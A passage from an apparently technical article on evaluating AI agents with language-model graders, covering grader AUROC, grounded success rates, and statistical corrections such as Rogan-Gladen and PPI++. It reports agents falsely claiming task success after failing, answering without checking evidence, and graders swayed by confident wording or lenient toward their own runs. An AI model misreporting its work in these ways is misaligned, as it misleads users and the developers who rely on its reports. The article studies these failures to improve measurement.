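Advani compared the scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A grader that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

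| Grader | Full trajectory | Last message removed | All the agent's prose removed | Full trajectory and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

No grader exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. With about 100 runs of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so most are compatible with guessing. Four of the five graders did better without the agent's last message, but the differences were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.632 even when given the task specification.

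The graders reacted strongly to admissions of failure. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the honest failure usually had the higher failure score. A good grader could also produce this result, since both runs failed and an admission is extra evidence of failure. But the same graders could barely distinguish false successes from real ones, so they seem to have detected failure mainly when the agent reported it.

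In a small experiment that tested the effect of wording more directly, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of honest failures as a confident claim of success, leaving every tool call unchanged. As graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 39%).

Some of the graders' apparent errors may come from the labels. An agent might cancel one order correctly and forget to change another. Its message about the cancellation would be true, but the run could count as a false success because the database was wrong. The expected database can also exclude a good solution, as in the loophole case. Separately, Advani's text classifiers read tool results cut to 300 characters. If the graders read the same shortened records, they lacked some of the evidence.

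The trajectories contained more useful information than the graders extracted. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. But it had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. That comparison included only false successes and honest failures, so the correct verdict was "not completed" for every run. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the graders missed the failures.

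### What this means for apologies and genuine attempts

FAC's rules on accuracy and apologies favor invented answers over admitted failures, which strengthens a tendency that graders already have.

False successes can change the ranking of agents. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of their queries, and the grader passes every real or false success and fails everything else. If 13% of an agent's failures are false successes, as with GPT-5.2, its measured success rate is 80 + 20 × 0.13 = 82.6%. If 79% are, as with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the rate is 80 + 20 × 0.79 = 95.8%. The 13-point gap comes entirely from how the agents report their failures.

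Giving credit for a "genuine attempt" doesn't fix this. A false claim of success looks like a completed attempt, so it passes easily. An honest report of failure passes only if the grader puts the leniency instruction ahead of the rule on apologies. The two agents then get more similar scores, but only because the success rate now includes honest failures as well as false successes.

A better rule would ignore apologies, and the developers could separately record whether the agent reported the result correctly. A run in which the agent failed and said so would then count as unsolved, but the records would distinguish it from a run in which the agent misled the user.

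Better prompt wording alone may not be enough. Advani tried a checklist that asked whether the tool results indicated success and whether the actions matched the request, but the best AUROC with it was 0.576. No grader scored above 0.65 with the skeptical version of the prompt either. Checking the database directly is safer where possible.

### Answers the agent never verified

A database check is rarely possible on live websites, but the grader can still compare the answer with what the agent saw. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this for 220 web tasks in English and Korean. For each task, people listed the information an agent would need to see to justify an answer, such as a product's price and size, without specifying which product to choose or which pages to visit.

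They report three success rates:

- **Task success:** the answer appears to complete the task. The prompt tells the grader not to require evidence for this.
- **Evidence success:** the answer also meets the previous standard, and the agent saw all the required information.
- **Grounded success:** in addition, what the agent saw supports every main claim in the answer.

These are the results for four agents on the 70 English tasks:

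| Agent's model | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| MolmoWeb 8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 61 of the 70 tasks, but only 39 of its answers were fully supported by what it had seen. Claude Opus 4.7 was ten points ahead of GPT-5.4 on task success but almost 16 points behind on grounded success. That reversal is uncertain because, with 70 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. On the 150 Korean tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 led by 17 points on task success and 3 on grounded success. Grounded success was lower than task success for every agent in both languages.

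An unsupported answer may still be right. In one task, a user with a finance background wanted a data analytics certificate for beginners on the learning site Coursera. The agent waited on the home page, where it could see a card for Google's certificate, and then recommended that certificate with details of its curriculum. The recommendation may have been good, but the agent never opened the course page to check that the certificate suited beginners.

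In another task, the user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the agent had seen only a list of loosely related search results. The user wanted to know what the site had published, so a plausible answer from memory didn't do what they asked.

A grading prompt has to specify when an answer needs evidence. Prices, availability and statements about a particular source need checking during the run, but general facts may not. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their strict standard can give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense. Grounded success measures verification, so the share of useful answers may be higher than the grounded success rate.

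Their tests also show that a grader may not make good use of the evidence in its prompt. Before judging a run, their grader writes down the text and visual details in each screenshot, then matches them to the answer's claims. With these notes, its verdicts agreed with people's on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on the length of the run. When the same model judged the screenshots directly, agreement was 58% to 72%. But the notes can leave out evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the answer, but the grader hadn't noted the relevant details.

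### Checking the trajectory item by item

Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Eval Judge*, built a grader that looks for evidence in the agent's log. A model turns the task into yes-or-no questions, and a search component finds passages in the log that bear on each one. The system then answers the questions, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter where necessary, and gives an overall verdict. They compared it with GPT-4o, which saw only the task and the final output:

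| Benchmark | Runs | GPT-4o, final output only | Item-by-item grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 42 | 57.1% correct | 61.9% correct |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 38 | 63.2% correct | 73.7% correct |

The new grader was right about two more runs on GAIA and four more on BigCodeBench, which is too few to show a reliable advantage. The agent had solved 28 of the 38 programming tasks, so a grader that marked every run as solved would also have been right 73.7% of the time.

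The other published figures don't fit those counts. For example, GPT-4o supposedly passed all the solved programming runs and failed a third of the unsolved ones. With 28 solved and 10 unsolved runs, its accuracy would have been about 82%, not 63.2%.

Bhonsle and colleagues found that their grader sometimes treated a passage in the agent's plan as proof that the agent had carried out the action. In another case, it trusted the log and passed a wrong answer about a researcher's first paper. A grader can therefore read the whole trajectory and still rely on the agent's own account, so the grading prompt should make clear that the agent's plans and claims are not evidence.

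Newer graders have done better with full trajectories. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, the grader reads the whole trajectory in one call. For each step, it marks which intermediate goal the agent was working on and whether the agent made progress toward it or completed it. These labels agreed closely with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for completion and 0.87 for progress.

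A grader may wrongly pass fewer criteria when it sees the steps together. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, compares a grader that reads the full trajectory with one that judges each step separately. The full-trajectory grader wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69. The per-step grader wrongly passed 188 and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people. This may be because a step can look successful on its own even if the agent later undoes it or never finishes the task.

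The choice of model still mattered when the full trajectory was available. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of only 0.51, because it rejected too many runs.

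## Checking a grader against people and correcting the success rate

To find out whether a grading prompt is too lenient or too harsh, a developer has to compare the grader's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same runs. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which the developer can use to improve the prompt and to correct the success rate for the remaining errors.

### Measuring the error rates

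A basic check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the runs the grader will judge, with enough from each agent to compare them.
2. Write down what counts as solved, including the rules for refusals, missing parts and broken tools. Give people and the grader the same text.
3. Have two people label each run without seeing the grader's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. They should see the full trajectory even if the grader reads only the final answer, because the check is meant to reveal what the grader misses.
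4. Split the sample in two. On one part, count the false passes and false fails, read them, and change the prompt.
5. Run the finished prompt on the other part, and use the error rates from that part only.

The split matters because a prompt chosen for doing well on a sample will look better on that sample than it really is. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 50 runs, each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, and their errors are independent. The highest-scoring prompt will appear to be right about 92% of the time.

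Comparing the number of false passes with the number of false fails shows which way to adjust the prompt. If an agent truly solves 40% of its queries, the lenient grader, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, should make about 18 false passes and 4 false fails in 200 labeled runs. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. In 50 runs, the grader should make four or five false passes and one false fail, a split that could easily be chance.

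Whether that grader is too lenient depends on what the verdicts are for. An overall success rate is accurate as long as the grader makes as many false passes as false fails. A stricter prompt is better for choosing training data, even if it understates the success rate.

### Choosing the people

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a grader's agreement with people can depend on which people are chosen. It uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B rate the same summaries. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

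Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. But their ratings depended mainly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, which made them useless for comparing systems. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 grader, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

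The experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, so the procedure may explain part of the gap. They were also rating quality, and people may agree more about whether a task was completed, such as whether an agent booked a hotel. Still, high agreement among labelers doesn't show that they are applying the intended standard. A developer should report who labeled the runs and what instructions they had.

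### Solving for the true success rate

Once both error rates are known, the formula for the measured success rate m can be solved for the true rate p:

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders. For the lenient grader, which measured 47%, it gives

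p = (0.47 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40

This recovers the true rate exactly because the example uses the exact error rates. In practice they come from a limited number of labels, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

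where n is the number of runs the grader judged, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labeled runs that people called unsolved and solved. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Suppose the grader has judged 1,000 runs, and people have labeled a separate random sample of the same agent's runs. The last column shows the margin if the developer ignores the grader and reports the share of labeled runs that people called solved.

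| Labeled runs | Rogan-Gladen correction | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% ± 11.4 points | 40% ± 13.6 points |
| 100 | 40% ± 8.5 points | 40% ± 9.6 points |
| 500 | 40% ± 5.1 points | 40% ± 4.3 points |

The uncorrected 47% would have a margin of only 3.1 points, so it looks more precise than any of these, but its interval of 44% to 50% excludes the true rate. With 50 labels, the large-sample formula gives an interval that is a little too narrow. Lee and colleagues' version, which adjusts for small samples, gives roughly 26% to 53%.

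With 500 labels, the corrected success rate is less precise than the rate estimated from the labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not to measure the agent's success directly. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the 1,000 graded runs, and more labels can't reduce that part.

Lee and colleagues' example, in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, is a poor guide to how many labels are needed. The corrected success rate in the example is zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which makes it narrower. For an agent that solves half its queries, the same grader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, would need about 640 labels for an interval that narrow, even with unlimited graded runs.

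The mix of solved and unsolved runs in the labeled set also affects precision. For the lenient grader, most of the uncertainty about its error rates comes from the specificity, and under Lee and colleagues' rule a developer would label about twice as many unsolved runs as solved ones. Nobody knows which runs are unsolved before labeling them, so this is practical mainly when labeled runs already exist. Choosing runs by the grader's verdict instead distorts both error rates unless the developer reweights the results.

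### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. On matched runs, J equals Mohammadi's paired discrimination. The lenient grader's J is 0.80, so the correction makes any error in the numerator 1.25 times as large. A grader whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60% has a J of 0.20, which makes the error five times as large. With 100 labels and 1,000 graded runs, that grader would give a margin of error of about 50 points in either direction.

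The formula can also return an impossible value. If the lenient grader passed only 10% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate would be −6%. A small negative value can be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the error rates don't apply to these runs.

A success rate corrected for grader error can be less precise than one estimated from human labels alone, even if the grader is well above chance. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited graded runs. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected rate is more precise for true success rates between about 17% and 83%.

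They then tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the labels more fully. In its simplest form, the developer takes the grader's success rate on all the runs, adds the share of the labeled sample that people call solved, and subtracts the share that the grader passes. If those shares are 40% and 47%, the correction lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points.

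Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the Rogan-Gladen estimator with a refined version called PPI++. PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the grader to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

p = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other runs − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose people judge 44% of 100 labeled runs solved, while the grader passes 50% of those runs but only 47% of the other 1,000. The labeled runs were probably a little easier than average, so the estimate should be lower than 44%. The weight λ that makes the estimate most precise is about 0.77 for the lenient grader, which gives 44 + 0.77 × (47 − 50) = 41.7%.

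PPI++ would give margins of about 8.7, 6.4 and 3.3 points for the three sample sizes in the table, smaller than either of the other methods would give. With 100 human labels, PPI++ is as precise as using about 230 human labels alone.

PPI++ also works better when the grader is poor. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone, while the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes more and more unstable.

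The drawback of the simple form of prediction-powered inference is that the labels must come from the agent being measured. If a developer uses labels from another agent that solves 60% of its queries, and the lenient grader passes 63% of that agent's runs, the adjustment is only −3 points. It turns the first agent's 47% into 44% instead of 40%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 40% if the grader's error rates were the same for both agents.

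### Why a correction may not transfer between agents

A grader's error rates often differ between agents. In the earlier example of two agents that each solve 80% of their queries, a grader that accepts every claim of success scores them 82.6% and 95.8%. Its specificity is 87% for the first agent and 21% for the second, which makes far more false claims. If the developer measures specificity on the first agent and uses it for both, the corrected rates are 80% and 95%, so the second agent's score is almost as inflated as before. Using the second agent's own specificity would correct its rate to 80%.

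Fiedler found the same problem with real graders. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large graded the answers. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true gap. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Math (true lead: 0.3) | Biology (true lead: 4.8) |
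|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models turned a small true lead for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33 points, a far larger error than with no correction. Separate error rates removed most of this bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

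Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero before using the same error rates for all of them. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not in math, where the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. When two agents are nearly tied, a small difference in the grader's error rates between them can change which one appears ahead.

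### A test for replacing a human expert

In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a grader could replace one human reviewer. Their human check covered 45 solutions to 15 exam cases. People wrote 15 of the solutions without AI and 15 with its help, and language models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five scored each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The highest and lowest of the three scores were 24 points apart on average.

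With that much disagreement, no single score is a reliable reference. Nagl and colleagues therefore used the alt-test, which Calderon and colleagues developed in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer.
2. For each solution that this reviewer scored, compare the reviewer's score and the grader's score with those of the remaining reviewers. Record which is closer.
3. Calculate how much more often the reviewer was closer than the grader. The grader wins if a statistical test shows that this advantage is less than 15 percentage points. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
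4. Repeat for every reviewer. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

GPT-5.4 mini won against three of the five reviewers on solutions that people wrote, with or without AI help, so it passed. It won against none on the model-written solutions.

The second result, on the model-written solutions, is better than it sounds. GPT-5.4 mini was closer to the other reviewers more often than two of the five human reviewers were. Against one of them, it was closer on 67% of solutions and the reviewer on 33%. This comparison didn't count as a win because the reviewer had scored only nine of these solutions, too few for the statistical test. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 per reviewer. The pass is also uncertain, since three wins out of five are compatible with a true win rate from about 15% to 95%.

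Other measures suggest that the grader really was less accurate on model-written solutions. The correlation between its scores and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and Cohen's kappa for pass-or-fail verdicts fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A developer who had checked the grader only on solutions written by people would have missed this drop.

The alt-test doesn't measure leniency, however. GPT-5.4 mini's average score was within half a point of the reviewers' average on both people's and models' solutions, so its errors mostly canceled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored people's solutions 7 points too high and models' solutions 18 points too high. If Nagl and colleagues had measured Gemini's leniency only on people's solutions and subtracted that amount, the models' scores would still have been 11 points too high.

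They also had six graders score the same solutions by twelve models, with 50 points as the pass mark. The average pass rate ranged from 58% to 88%, depending on the grader. After they subtracted each grader's average deviation from the reviewers, the range was 46% to 62%. This roughly halved the disagreement between graders. The rest may have remained because the correction relied on only 15 model-written solutions and treated each grader's deviation as constant.

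### How often researchers check their graders

The abstract of *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that "fewer than 8% of papers" validate language-model graders against people. The study used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and then analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation. The percentage apparently refers to all 3,334, including those that used no grader. Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead report it as a percentage of studies that used a language-model grader.

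Their yearly figures support this reading. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a language-model grader and 16% validated one against people. If both percentages refer to all of that year's papers, about a third of the papers that used a grader validated it, a much higher share than 8%.

The count is approximate because the extraction agreed with human readers about whether a validation was present for 89% of 90 papers. The count also covers tasks such as translation and dialogue, so the rate for agent benchmarks could differ.

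A published check can also look stronger than it is. In Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the grader, GPT-4.1, judges an agent's progress one subgoal at a time, such as whether the agent turned on the Wi-Fi. It judges each subgoal several times, and the majority verdict counts. For runs by a GPT-5 agent, these verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.92 on another. The results for other agents varied more:

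| Agent | Kappa on tau2-bench airline tasks | Kappa on ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42 subgoals) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

Agreement was lowest on both benchmarks when GPT-4.1 graded its own runs. It may have graded them too leniently, but each check covered only 27 to 42 subgoals, so the difference could also be chance. Chong and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were false passes, which would help distinguish leniency from chance.

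They also counted a subgoal as agreement whenever the human annotator marked it "ambiguous", which raises every kappa in the table if there were any such cases. They give no results for single verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the repeated grading helped.
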